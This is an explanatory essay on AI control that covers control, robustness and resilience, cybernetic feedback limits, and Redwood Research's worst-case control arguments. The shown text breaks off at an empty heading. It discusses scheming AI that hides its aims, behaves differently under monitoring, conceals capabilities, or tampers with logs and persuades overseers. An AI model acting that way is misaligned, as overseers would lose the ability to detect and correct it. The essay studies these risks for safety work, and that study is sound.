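# AI control: what it means, how it relates to robustness and resilience, and what it can guarantee

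## What control, robustness and resilience mean

AI control is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing unacceptable harm, and of how people can remain able to direct, correct and stop them. The field takes most of its vocabulary from engineering and the study of self-regulating systems, and researchers often use the same word to mean different things. These differences matter because each meaning implies a different guarantee. A control engineer who calls a machine "under control" means that it will stay near a target while conditions vary in ways the engineer has modelled. An AI safety researcher may use the phrase to mean that the AI could not do serious damage even if it tried.

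### The basic terms

In its broadest sense, control is the ability to keep a system's behaviour, or its effects, within chosen limits. For example, a dog on a lead may pull towards the road, but its owner decides how far it gets. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, which includes adjusting or halting a system that acts in unwanted ways.

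Alignment is a match between an AI's aims and behaviour and what its developers, users or society intend. A dog that walks at its owner's side without a lead, because it wants to, is aligned. An AI can be controlled without being aligned, or aligned without being controlled, just as a vicious dog can be muzzled and a dog that seems gentle can run loose. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which alignment failed in a real system. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that fitted its training but not the researchers' intention.

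Robustness is the ability to keep working as specified under a stated range of disturbances. A disturbance is anything, accidental or deliberate, that pushes a system away from its intended behaviour. A dog that stays at heel past cyclists and other dogs is robust to those disturbances, but this doesn't show that it will stay at heel near deer.

Many definitions of robustness don't specify the range of conditions they cover. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a study of robustness under the European Union's AI Act, cites a technical standard for neural networks that defines robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances. No system could meet that definition, and no test could confirm that one did. The study also collects narrower definitions from research. Under one, a text classifier is robust if its answer stays the same when some words are swapped. Under others, a model is robust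 if its performance doesn't depend on its parameters being exactly right, or if it copes with unforeseen changes in real-world data. The study concludes that robustness depends on the assumptions and goals behind a system. This seems right, and it means that a claim that a model is robust is incomplete unless it specifies the conditions.

*Resilient-native and Intelligent NextG Systems* (Bennis, 2025), a paper on wireless networks, models robustness as a min-max problem. The designer decides which set of disturbances, W, to consider, finds the largest loss each design could suffer under any disturbance in W, and chooses the design for which that loss is smallest. The result is a worst-case guarantee, but only for disturbances in W. The calculation leaves out all others, which is why Bennis calls robust control "robust, yet inherently fragile".

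Resilience is the capacity to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks, including unforeseen ones. It matters once something has gone wrong. If a dog bolts, for example, a fence protects the neighbour's hens, a phone number on the collar helps the owner get the dog back, and the owner can then buy a stronger lead. *Trustworthy Edge AI* (2026) contrasts resilience with two older engineering aims: reliability, which makes failure less likely, and fault tolerance, which deals with failures that designers have listed in advance.

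In AI policy, "resilience" usually refers to society rather than to AI systems. Bengio and colleagues define societal resilience as the ability of a society's systems to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks or harms from general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can do many kinds of task. Resistance lowers the likelihood or severity of a shock before it comes. Absorption keeps critical functions going during the shock, recovery restores normal working afterwards, and adaptation changes society's systems so that the next shock does less harm.

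Writers disagree about whether robustness is part of resilience or contrasts with it. *Contested logistics* (2025), a study of strategic highways and railways, contrasts the two. A robust network keeps functioning through a disruption, while a resilient one, whose planners assumed it would fail at some point, suffers the disruption and recovers quickly. *Resilience in Trustworthy Wireless Systems* (2026) counts robustness as one of four dimensions of resilience, along with adaptability, survivability and recoverability. It gives the example of people exposed to viruses. Robust people stay healthy without changing their behavior, while adaptive people monitor their health and change their habits or take medicine.

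Whether resistance counts as part of resilience is partly a matter of classification, but a broad definition can mislead. Bengio and colleagues include resistance in their main text but leave it out of their glossary definition. One of their examples of resistance is screening orders for synthetic DNA, which most people would call prevention. A government could fund a good deal of "resilience" in this wide sense and still have no plan for what to do after a failure.

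Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They distinguish an active form, in which AI systems undermine the people overseeing them, from a passive form, in which people rely on AI so heavily for decisions that their own control weakens. The active form requires an AI with the capabilities to undermine control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gives it access and opportunity. Alignment addresses the propensity, and control, in most senses of the term, addresses the opportunity. Experts disagree widely about how likely such scenarios are. Some consider human extinction a plausible result, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch the danger in time.

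### From cybernetics to the "control problem"

The technical meaning of "control" owes most to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) traces the word from his 1948 book *Cybernetics*. For Wiener, control meant using communication and feedback to regulate a system's behaviour towards a goal. Cybernetics combined control engineering with neurophysiology, statistical mechanics and information theory. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), which applies cybernetics to present-day AI agents, credits Wiener and Claude Shannon with the insight that control is ultimately a problem of information flow. A regulator that receives information about a disturbance too late cannot correct it, however powerful the regulator is. The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby added the principle of requisite variety, which states that a regulator needs enough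 different responses to match the disturbances it faces.

Engineers then gave the word a narrow and useful sense. In a 1990 textbook that Chin and colleagues quote, the aim of a control system is to make some output y behave in a desired way by manipulating some input u. Management writers use "control" for the process by which managers see that their staff carry out a strategy, and armies use it for a commander's authority over subordinate units. Unlike a boiler, a subordinate can understand an order and decide against it, and worries about advanced AI have always been closer to this case.

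Those worries are as old as the field. Bengio and colleagues trace them to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Wiener. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term "control problem" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The problem is how the people who build a superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the human level, can make sure that it does not harm their interests. Bostrom divided the possible methods of control into capability control, which limits what the system can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it wants.

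Later writers separated the two halves. The computer scientist Stuart Russell put "the problem of control" in the subtitle of *Human Compatible* (2019). Chin and colleagues read him as meaning the difficulty of getting highly capable systems to act reliably on human intentions, which is close to what others call alignment. *AI Control* (2023), by Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues, instead supposes that a model might be trying to subvert its safeguards and asks whether they would still hold. Many AI safety researchers now use "AI control" in this worst-case sense, to mean what one relies on when alignment may have failed.

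The older senses of "control" are still in use. Chin and colleagues complain that much of the literature on "loss of control" never establishes what control is, and that the phrase usually refers to losing control of the AI rather than of the things people care about, such as a reliable food supply. They define control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them.

### How official usage has moved

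The meaning of "control" shifted within about a year in the Singapore Consensus, a research agenda that came out of a conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries. The first edition, *The Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), divided AI safety research into risk assessment, development and control. Control covered monitoring and intervening in individual AI systems, monitoring the wider AI ecosystem, and research on societal resilience, which got a single paragraph. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, a summary by officials from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, kept the same arrangement and included research to strengthen society's infrastructure among the tasks of control.

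The second edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), made societal resilience a "distinct fourth pillar", citing growing misuse and malfunction incidents as evidence that efforts to prevent harm were not enough on their own. Ecosystem monitoring moved from the control chapter to the resilience chapter, which also gained a section on incident response and another on infrastructure and institutions for AI agents. The control chapter still covers the running system and the people or programs watching it. Both editions define control in the glossary, in identical words, as monitoring a system after its creation and intervening where needed, often in a feedback loop, so that it behaves as desired. The 2026 chapters fit that definition better than the 2025 ones did.

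Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are the best argument for the split. A developer can monitor and halt a model on its own servers but cannot recall copies that other people run on theirs. Casper and Mindermann cite estimates that open-weight models trail the most advanced closed models by only 3 to 12 months. They call resilience research essential because preventing the misuse of open models is hard.

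The incidents are weaker evidence than they look. The same edition says existing methods could have prevented many of them if developers had had stronger incentives to use them. The incidents therefore show that prevention, as companies now practise it, sometimes fails, but not what better prevention could achieve. They also don't prove that resilience works, and Bengio and colleagues find little concrete evidence on how well most resilience measures perform against AI risks.

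### Two systems and a stream of shocks

How much weight prevention should get relative to recovery depends on the shocks a system faces. For example, systems A and B each produce 100 units a day. System A loses nothing from shocks up to size 10, but a larger shock stops all its output for 30 days. System B loses 40 units a day for 2 days after a shock of any size.

A therefore loses 100 × 30 = 3,000 units in a large shock and nothing in a small one. B loses 40 × 2 = 80 units in every shock. If a fraction p of shocks are large, A loses 3,000p units per shock on average, which equals B's loss when p = 80/3,000 ≈ 0.027. B does better when more than about 1 shock in 37 is large.

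| Large shocks in every 100 | Units A loses | Units B loses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8,000 |
| 2 | 6,000 | 8,000 |
| 3 | 9,000 | 8,000 |
| 10 | 30,000 | 8,000 |

*On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) measures the resilience of AI agents that manage congestion on a power grid. One measure is the area between the performance curves of a disturbed agent and an undisturbed one, which grows when the drop in performance is deeper or lasts longer. A second measure counts how long the agent's performance keeps falling and how long it takes to recover.

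An inspector who tested both systems with shocks up to size 10 would give A a perfect record and worry about B. A is robust to shocks in that range, but no number of further tests within it would reveal the 30-day stoppage beyond it. Systems like A may be common. *A Test of Highly Optimized Tolerance Reveals Fragile Cell-Cycle Mechanisms* (Nayak, Salim and colleagues, 2008) used three models of the cell cycle to test Carlson and Doyle's hypothesis that highly evolved networks can resist some perturbations while remaining extremely sensitive to others.

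Beyond the stated range, the important measures are how much a system loses and how soon it recovers. If A's owners could cut the stoppage from 30 days to 10, A would lose 1,000 units in a large shock and would stay ahead of B until about 1 shock in 12 was large. A system that tolerated small shocks as well as A and recovered from large ones as well as B would beat both, but it would need extra resources. Bennis notes that robust designs often consume more resources, for instance through redundant parts, and that preparing for every conceivable combination of failures soon becomes impractical.

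The example overstates B's resilience by assuming that B loses 80 units however large the shock. No real system recovers from everything, so B's resilience also has a range, which the example doesn't state. The example also compares averages, but a hospital that could not survive 30 days without power would choose B even if large shocks were very rare. If a large shock would permanently destroy either system, only preventing the shock would help. Much of the dispute about AI is over whether its worst failures are of that kind.

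### The views in dispute

The oldest view treats control as regulation by feedback, which means repeatedly sensing, deciding and intervening. Researchers who do not want to depend on an AI's intentions look for safeguards that hold even if the AI works against them. Others prefer mathematical proof and physical limits, and hope for assurances like those for jet engines and nuclear reactors. Casper and Mindermann judge such assurances to be out of reach for the most advanced AI with current methods. Sceptics argue that nobody can guarantee control of a sufficiently capable AI at all. Advocates of resilience expect some failures whatever developers do, and would put more effort into surviving them. For Chin and colleagues, the test is whether people can still set and reach their own goals, whatever the machines are doing. These views differ on what a given form of control guarantees, against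 what, and on which assumptions.

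## Control as regulation by feedback

A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the setting, switches the heating on or off, and measures again. It needs no information about why the room is cold, so it makes the same correction for a frost as for an open window. Autopilots and chemical plants use the same kind of feedback loop, and some control engineers and system-safety researchers apply the idea to AI. They hold that control exists only while the loop is running, and that safety is a property of the whole loop, which includes the AI, the sensors, the person or system that decides, and the means of acting on the decision.

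The best argument for this view is that feedback can get reliable results out of unreliable parts, which is what anyone working with a capable but erratic AI would want. *Feedback Fundamentals* (2020), a set of lecture slides from Lund University, lists this among the good properties of feedback and gives the feedback amplifier as the example. Suppose an amplifier multiplies its input by A, and A drifts between 5,000 and 20,000. An engineer adds a circuit that subtracts a hundredth of the output from the input. The overall gain is now A/(1 + A/100), which is 98.0 when A is 5,000 and 99.5 when A is 20,000. A fourfold change in A therefore changes the overall gain by about 1.5 percent.

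However, feedback makes the system's reliability depend on the sensor rather than the regulated part. If the circuit that returns the hundredth is off by 10 percent, the overall gain is off by nearly 10 percent too, however powerful the amplifier is. According to the slides, feedback may also cause instability, and it feeds measurement noise into the system.

### Accidents as inadequate control

Nancy Leveson, a system-safety researcher at MIT, applied this view to safety in a 2004 paper and in her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). She explains accidents as inadequate control, in which a system violates constraints that its feedback loops should have enforced. Engineers had usually explained an accident as a chain of events that began when something broke.

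One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Most likely, the landing legs produced a brief false signal as they unfolded, and the software treated it as touchdown and cut the engines while the craft was still tens of metres up. Such noise was normal for the legs, and the software met its written requirements. No part had broken, but the designers had overlooked how the parts would interact.

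Leveson's method for finding such flaws in advance examines each command that a controller can give. The controller may fail to give a command when the situation requires it, give one that does harm, give the right one too early or too late, or end it too soon or too late. A command to pause an AI agent that handles payments can go wrong in all these ways. The overseer may fail to pause the agent while it is sending money to the wrong people. A pause in the middle of a transfer may leave money debited from one account but not credited to the other. The overseer may also pause the agent only after the money has gone, or lift the pause before anyone has found the cause of the error.

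If Leveson is right, testing a model on its own cannot show that it is safe, because the same model may be harmless with one set of permissions and sensors and dangerous with another. However, her method lists hazards and constraints without estimating the probability of harm, and an analyst who misunderstands the system will leave hazards off the list.

### Sensing, deciding and intervening

Any of the three steps can fail. Chin and colleagues illustrate a sensing failure with Air France Flight 447, whose crew lost control of the aircraft after ice crystals blocked its airspeed sensors. Sensing an AI is harder than sensing airspeed, partly because it is unclear what a bad reading looks like. Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues point out in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (2025) that when a system maps inputs to outputs in a fixed way, a change in the mapping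 is a warning sign. But a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, adjusts its behaviour to the context it receives. A monitor that raised an alarm at every change would do so constantly, so it needs a way to tell which changes are appropriate. A system may also behave differently when it detects that it is being monitored. Chin and colleagues report that Meta's safety policy lists awareness of tests and monitors among the capabilities that could lead to loss of control.

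Good data don't guarantee good decisions. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it struck and killed her, but failed to classify her accurately as a pedestrian or predict her path. Chin and colleagues connect such cases to the good regulator theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970), according to which a good regulator must contain a model of what it regulates. An AI's overseer therefore needs some way to predict what the AI will do next and how it will respond to a correction.

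An alarm alone is a poor basis for a decision. Ullrich and colleagues consider a self-driving car whose monitor reports that its perception software is working outside its specification. The report doesn't include the positions of other cars. If the planning software is designed for the worst case and makes an emergency stop every time, it may endanger the drivers behind. Ullrich and colleagues suggest that the system should instead keep its last good data, use them to generate the most likely dangerous scenarios, and plan a stop that would be safe in those scenarios. They haven't built or tested such a system.

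An intervention has to be strong enough, in the right place and in time. The racing driver Ayrton Senna died in 1994 after his steering column broke and he could no longer steer the car. With AI, delay is likely to be the more common problem. If an agent makes 30 changes a minute to a database and its reviewer takes 10 minutes to notice a mistake, the agent will have made 300 changes by the time it stops, and stopping it won't undo them.

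Adding a person to the loop doesn't necessarily help. Chin and colleagues describe an overseer whose abilities don't match the complexity of the process. The overseer can't decide what to do, does nothing, and is effectively outside the loop. The researchers call this a predictable failure because the design makes it foreseeable.

### How many responses a regulator needs

Even a loop that senses perfectly will fail if it has no suitable response. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, put numbers on this by treating regulation as a game. D, the source of disturbances, picks a row of a table. R, the regulator, sees the choice and picks a column. The cell where they meet is the outcome. Here D has six moves and R has two:

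| Disturbance | Outcome under response 1 | Outcome under response 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | d |
| 2 | b | e |
| 3 | c | f |
| 4 | d | a |
| 5 | e | b |
| 6 | f | c |

If R always gives response 1, all six outcomes can occur. If R instead gives response 1 to disturbances 1 to 3 and response 2 to disturbances 4 to 6, only a, b and c can occur. Under either response, different disturbances give different outcomes, so each outcome appears at most once in a column and at most twice in the table. Any strategy for handling all six disturbances therefore allows at least 6/2 = 3 outcomes. If a is the only acceptable outcome, R can secure it against only two of the six disturbances.

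The general form of the result is Ashby's law of requisite variety:

H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(R)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For n equally likely possibilities, it equals log₂ n. H(D) is the uncertainty about which disturbance will come, H(R) is the variety of the regulator's responses, and H(E) is the variety that remains in the outcomes. A perfect regulator would reduce H(E) to zero. With six equally likely disturbances and two equally frequent responses, H(E) is at least log₂ 6 − log₂ 2 = log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits.

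Ashby's full inequality contains one more term: H(E) ≥ H(D) + H_D(R) − H(R). H_D(R) is the uncertainty about the response that remains once the disturbance is known. A regulator that responds at random raises H_D(R) as much as H(R) and gains nothing, so variety in its responses helps only when it depends on the disturbance.

The condition about different outcomes matters a great deal. If each outcome could appear three times in a column, two responses might be enough to hold six disturbances to a single outcome. A tortoise's shell, Ashby's example of passive defence, reduces many kinds of blow and bite to the same negligible disturbance, so the tortoise doesn't need a separate response to each. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a web page on Ashby's principle, subtracts a further term, K, for this kind of buffering. Limits on an AI's access work like the shell. If an agent has no connection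 to the bank, the payments it drafts don't change the balance.

Ashby also showed that a regulator can't correct more than its channels can carry. In one of his exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each able to manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. Ten signallers each send 60 letters a minute for 8 hours, at 2 bits a letter, for a total of 576,000 bits a day, under 6 percent of the enemy's 10 million. The general's orders, at 500 bits a minute for 12 hours, carry only 360,000, so complete regulation is impossible however talented the general is. A person overseeing a hundred AI agents is in a similar position. By Ashby's figure, people read about 200 words a minute, so if each agent writes at that speed, the overseer can read 1 percent of the output. Other programs can filter the rest, but those filters become part of the loop and need checking too.

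The law gives only a minimum, because a regulator with plenty of responses may still lack the right one or not use it. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will actually do, and only what it will do counts towards requisite variety. For example, if a company could shut down its AI service but never would because of the lost income, shutdown doesn't count as one of its responses.

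H(D), the variety of the disturbances, is hard to determine for AI. Ashby's law is arithmetic and, as he remarked, does not depend on experiment, but applying it requires a list of the disturbances, and nobody can list everything a general-purpose model might do. The law therefore supports narrow permissions better than it supports any claim that an overseer has enough responses.

### Robustness as a distance from the model

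Control engineers know that their models are wrong, and their theory of robustness puts a limit on how wrong a model can be before the loop fails. In a common version, the real system G is

G = G₀(1 + WΔ)

where G₀ is the model, W is the largest proportional error that the engineers allow for at each frequency, and Δ is an unknown factor no larger than 1. The loop is robustly stable if it is stable for every G in this set, which means that disturbances die away instead of growing. When the loop is stable for the model itself, the test is that |W·T| stays below 1 at every frequency. T measures how strongly the output follows the loop's commands. It is tied to the sensitivity S, the share of a disturbance that gets through, by S + T = 1.

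Engineers can't safely use strong feedback at frequencies where their model of the system may be very inaccurate. If the error at some frequency could be as large as four times the model's own value, then W = 4, so T must be smaller than 1/4 and S must be larger than 3/4. The loop can then remove less than a quarter of any disturbance at that frequency.

An optimal design is not necessarily robust. In the 1970s the standard optimal design was the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) regulator, which combines a filter that estimates the system's state from noisy measurements with a controller that acts on the estimate to minimize a combined penalty on error and control effort. Engineers already knew that the controller alone, given perfect knowledge of the state, is guaranteed to keep the system stable even if its commands have only slightly more than half their expected effect, or many times that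 effect. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that the full regulator has no guaranteed margin for such errors, however small.

Doyle proved it with a small counterexample. Let m be the real strength of the commands divided by their strength in the model. The loop can be stable only if

m < 1 + 1/(df), where f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ)

Here q is the weight the designer puts on accuracy, and σ is the intensity of the random noise that drives the system. With q and σ both equal to 1, df is about 17.9, and the loop becomes unstable if the commands are 6 percent stronger than the model assumes. With both equal to 10,000, an error of one part in 10,000 is enough to make it unstable. Raising q and σ can make the margin arbitrarily small, even though engineers had regarded such changes as ways of improving the design.

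Many LQG regulators work well, but Doyle pointed out that optimality doesn't ensure that they do, so engineers have to test the margins of each design. Similarly, when an AI system does extremely well under the conditions its developers had in mind, its score doesn't show how far those conditions can shift before the system fails.

### What feedback cannot remove

Hendrik Bode found a limit that applies to every controller, well designed or not. For a stable system in a single linear loop, where the system and the controller both have finite bandwidth,

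∫₀^∞ ln|S(jω)| dω = 0

where ω is frequency. The logarithm is negative where the loop suppresses disturbances and positive where it amplifies them, and over all frequencies the two cancel exactly. Stein (1989), in *Respect the Unstable*, devoted a lecture to this limit. In the published version Stein (2003) calls the conserved quantity "dirt" and compares the designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt around but never gets rid of it.

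Stein argues that real hardware behaves predictably only up to some frequency, which he calls the available bandwidth. Nearly all the amplification has to fit below that frequency, although in principle the designer could spread it thinly over an infinite range. Suppose a designer cuts disturbances to a tenth between 0 and 1 radian per second. If the available bandwidth is 10 radians per second, the loop can spread the amplification evenly between 1 and 10, where it amplifies disturbances by a factor of 1.29. If the available bandwidth is only 2, the amplification has to fit between 1 and 2, and the factor rises to 10.

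Unstable systems, which diverge if left alone, are worse. The integral then equals π times the sum of the rates at which the unstable modes grow, so amplification outweighs suppression. Stein uses the example of balancing a stick on the hand. A stick of length L falls away at a rate of √(g/L), where g is the acceleration of gravity, and a person can correct it up to about 10 to 15 radians per second. If the limit is 12.5 and sensitivity is the same across the whole range, the smallest possible amplification of disturbances is 2.2 times for a stick one metre long, 3.2 times at 45 centimetres and 12 times at 10 centimetres. With so much amplification, small imperfections are enough to bring the stick down.

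Stein adds that a loop around an unstable system is only locally stable. Once the stick has tilted too far, the hand can't move fast enough to keep it from falling. His examples are the 1989 crash of a Gripen fighter prototype and the Chernobyl reactor accident, both of which involved "explicit, traceable responsibilities of control systems".

Bode's integral is a theorem about linear feedback loops, and its numbers don't carry over to a language model. Stein's argument about speed seems to apply more broadly. If an AI agent builds on its own mistakes, its overseers need to correct errors faster than the errors compound. They should also check whether tighter control in one area has weakened it in another. For example, a company that reviews every large payment very closely may draw its reviewers away from small ones, though no law fixes the size of that tradeoff.

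Around 2000, Jean Carlson and Doyle argued more broadly that systems designed to withstand common disturbances can be fragile to unexpected ones, and called such systems "robust yet fragile". One of their models is a forest on a grid where sparks land more often in some places than in others. A planner arranges firebreaks to keep as much timber as possible on average. The resulting forest is dense and loses little to ordinary sparks, but a gap in a firebreak can cause an enormous fire. So can a change in where sparks land, because the planner has put most of the firebreaks where they usually land.

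Their claim is about what optimization tends to produce, so it is weaker than Bode's theorem. It still gives developers a reason to worry about an AI whose safeguards they have tuned, one by one, against a list of known failures. It doesn't show that the safeguards were a mistake, since a forest without firebreaks burns more often than one with them.

### Stability and robustness for AI systems

Ullrich and colleagues try to give AI engineers the definitions that control engineers already have. They represent an AI system as P(Y|X), the probability of each output Y given an input X, and define properties relative to circumstances the developers specify in advance.

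A system is robust if P(Y|X) stays the same for any two circumstances within the stated ranges, such as two levels of sensor noise. The paper defines a separate property, sensitivity, for circumstances that should change the behaviour. A system is sensitive if its output probabilities shift by an amount within a stated band whenever a specified factor changes by more than a threshold. For example, a self-driving car should change its plans when a child on the pavement moves slightly differently. A tester can check this without looking inside the software.

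Stability applies only to systems with an internal memory that new inputs keep updating. The paper measures how much a system's behaviour changes from step t−1 to step t by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D[t], a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The system is stable if D[t] never grows while circumstances stay the same. The paper classifies an ordinary transformer as having no such memory, because earlier uses don't affect later ones. An agent that keeps notes and rereads them would presumably count as having one.

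The scheme's main merit is that it forces developers to write down their assumptions. They must specify which factors a system is robust to and within what bounds, which vaguer definitions of robustness leave out. The definitions still need work. For example, the one for robustness requires probabilities to be exactly equal, and few real systems could meet that requirement under sensor noise.

The definition of stability has a more serious gap. Ullrich and colleagues model it on a condition of the mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, in which a quantity that never increases keeps a system near its resting point. Lyapunov's quantity measures how far the system is from that point, whereas D[t] measures how fast the behaviour is changing. A system that drifts indefinitely by the same amount at every step therefore counts as stable. A system that settles quickly into harmful behaviour also counts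 as stable, unless the specification excludes that behaviour. The paper provides terms for describing guarantees but does not yet establish any, because it leaves implementation and evaluation to future work.

### Regulating an AI without a model of it

The most obvious objection to this approach is that nobody has a tractable model of the dynamics of large AI models. An aircraft engineer can write down equations for a wing. A large neural network is also made of equations, in a sense, but nobody can use its billions of parameters to predict how it will behave over a week of work. Ullrich and colleagues concede much of this, writing that control theory developed around explicit mathematical descriptions and that its methods don't transfer easily to systems that learn an implicit one from data. Robustness theory relies on measuring how far a system is from its model, so it can't be applied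 without one.

Defenders of feedback reply that regulation has never required complete knowledge. Psych Safety's *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, a summary of Ashby's book, mentions his case of the "very large system", which people must regulate even though it is too big to specify or know fully. Doctors and central bankers regulate systems like this. Ullrich and colleagues propose monitors that compare an AI's inputs and outputs with records from its development, which work even if nobody can interpret its internal states. They liken these monitors to observers, which control engineers use to estimate quantities they can't measure.

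Comparing AI monitors to observers in control engineering overstates what the monitors can do. An observer combines measurements with a model of the system, and it can recover only the hidden quantities that affect the measurements. If two AI systems have given the same outputs so far, a monitor that sees only inputs and outputs cannot tell them apart, even if they would act very differently later.

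A better reply is to model the system the AI controls instead of the AI itself. Predictive safety filters, which Ullrich and colleagues cite, do this for learned controllers. The filter takes the controller's proposed action, uses a model of the vehicle to check whether a safe course would remain afterwards, and substitutes a safer action if not. It needs equations for the vehicle but not for the neural network. This approach suits cars, drones and power grids, whose physics engineers know well, but it is weak for an agent that writes software or negotiates by email, because nobody has equations for what happens next. The agent's overseers can still run a feedback loop and correct what they notice, but they can't state a margin.

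### When the disturbance is an opponent

The other main objection is that an AI that resists correction can study the system that regulates it, unlike an ordinary disturbance such as a gust of wind hitting a plane on autopilot. The AI might look for the disturbance its overseers handle worst, wait until they are busy, or interfere with the feedback loop itself.

Cyberneticians considered opponents from the start. Ashby's examples include a mouse escaping a cat and a fencer in a duel as well as the general, and in his game D may be as cunning as possible. Requisite variety depends on the number of possible moves, whatever the motive behind them. Robust control is similar in that a loop that is stable for every system in a set is also stable for the one an enemy would have picked. Leveson and William Young argued in 2014 that engineers could treat security as they treat safety, because the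 two fields differ mainly in whether somebody intends the loss, and the constraints a system must enforce are often the same either way.

These replies show that the theory can include an opponent, but regulation then depends above all on a clear view of the opponent's move. In the simplest of Ashby's games, D and R have three moves each, and each row and column of the table contains the winning outcome once. R sees D's move first and wins every time. If R has to choose without seeing it, a competent D can hold R to one win in three. If D can find out R's move in advance, R never wins. The full form of Ashby's law leads to the same conclusion, because responses that don't depend on the disturbance leave H(E) no lower than H(D). If an AI could hide what it was doing, its overseers would still have all their responses, but those responses would lose most of their value.

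In Ashby's game, D also has no way to falsify what R sees or to tamper with R itself. An AI with enough access could alter the logs or persuade the person who reads them. It is therefore sound advice to keep the sensors beyond the AI's reach. As with the amplifier, the loop can be no more accurate than its sensor, but here the regulated part may also be interfering with the sensor.

Worst-case design also needs a limit on how bad the worst case can be. For wind gusts, that limit comes from decades of weather records. A new AI has no such records, and the results of tests that might replace them depend on how the AI chooses to behave during testing.

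## Control that does not rely on the AI's intentions

If an AI can choose how to behave during a test, good behaviour in the test is weak evidence about its aims. Many AI safety researchers therefore look for safeguards that would hold whatever those aims were. Redwood Research did most to establish this approach. Its web page *AI Control* calls an AI controlled if it is "unable to cause damage even if it is egregiously misaligned". Developers can check this kind of control, known as worst-case control, by measuring what the AI is able to do, without first finding out what it wants.

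Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* sets out this view and compares the problem to that of dishonest staff. A company can't be sure that none of its employees has taken a bribe, but it can arrange its systems so that a bribed employee couldn't do much damage. This is usually easier than making sure that every employee is honest.

### Ability instead of intention

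Let A be the set of all strategies that the AI could carry out. Under a given set of safeguards, each strategy a leads to unacceptable harm with some probability P(harm | a). Worst-case control is the claim that

max P(harm | a) ≤ ε, over all a in A

where ε is the risk that the developer will accept. Alignment is the claim that the AI will pick a strategy for which P(harm | a) is low, even though other strategies in A may be disastrous.

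The formula resembles Bennis's account of robustness, in which a design has to withstand the worst disturbance in a set W. But A contains whatever the AI turns out to be capable of, so nobody chooses it the way designers choose W. Ordinary robustness also assumes that trouble comes from outside the system, such as from noise, odd inputs or an attacker, whereas here it comes from the AI itself. If engineers had made the agent that ran to the coin's old position immune to every kind of sensor noise, it would still have run there, and more reliably.

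Supporters of worst-case control propose using it alongside alignment. They worry most about scheming, in which an AI hides its aims and chooses the actions most likely to bring it power eventually. Redwood Research points out that a scheming AI can cause a catastrophe only if both alignment and control have failed. If there is a 10 percent chance that a model is scheming, and a schemer would defeat the safeguards 5 percent of the time, the risk is 0.5 percent. *Position* (2026), a paper on controllability, argues that better alignment doesn't make control unnecessary, because a tendency to behave well and an enforceable limit on behaviour are different safety properties. It concedes that badly designed controls can make a useful system brittle or overcautious.

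Redwood Research counts catching an AI in the act as a success. It aims to prevent a scheming AI from causing a catastrophe before somebody catches it. After that, safety depends on how people respond, and Redwood Research hopes they would be far more willing to shut the system down. This form of worst-case control therefore relies partly on resilience, since it assumes that people will respond well the first time they catch the AI.

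### What the argument assumes

The argument has three premises: developers can put an upper bound on the AI's capabilities, they have tested the safeguards against an attacker at least that capable, and deployment resembles the test.

To bound an AI's abilities, developers identify tasks it would have to manage to do serious harm, train it on them, and check whether it still fails, ideally by a wide margin. If they set the bound too low, the AI can use strategies that nobody considered. Suppose a company lets an AI maintain its billing software because tests suggest that the AI can't find new flaws in the operating system. If it can, the restrictions on its account may be worthless, however well they performed in the tests. The AI might also have hidden its ability. Training it on the task should make that harder, but Redwood Research doesn't expect to rule it out completely.

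The testers who play the attacker, known as a red team, can try only the strategies they think of. The worst result they produce is a bound on the worst the AI could produce only if their best attack is at least as good as the AI's. Otherwise, the failure rate may be low because the testers missed a better attack. Redwood Research argues that people can stay ahead of the AI for a while because they have more time, know more about the safeguards and can try again after a failure, whereas an AI that fails once may get no second chance. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, list similar advantages but warn that an AI with superhuman outputs might also produce superhuman plans for evading control.

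Deployment conditions can come to differ from test conditions, for example when a developer gives the AI new tools or the AI continues to learn. Clymer and colleagues therefore limit each argument to a stated setting and period, after which evaluators must reassess it. Anyone who steals a copy of the model's weights (the parameters that make it work) or downloads an open-weight model can run it without any safeguards.

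Even if an evaluation of its own method put the chance of catastrophe from scheming models below 1 percent, Redwood Research would guess that the real figure was 5 to 20 percent, because the evaluation might have failed. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1 percent as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe over a deployment period. If the chance of scheming were 10 percent, a 1 percent risk of catastrophe given scheming would just meet that standard, but a risk of 5 to 20 percent would put the overall chance at 0.5 to 2 percent. Redwood Research's range is a judgement rather than a measurement, but any bias would probably be in favour of its own method.

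### Four types of safety argument

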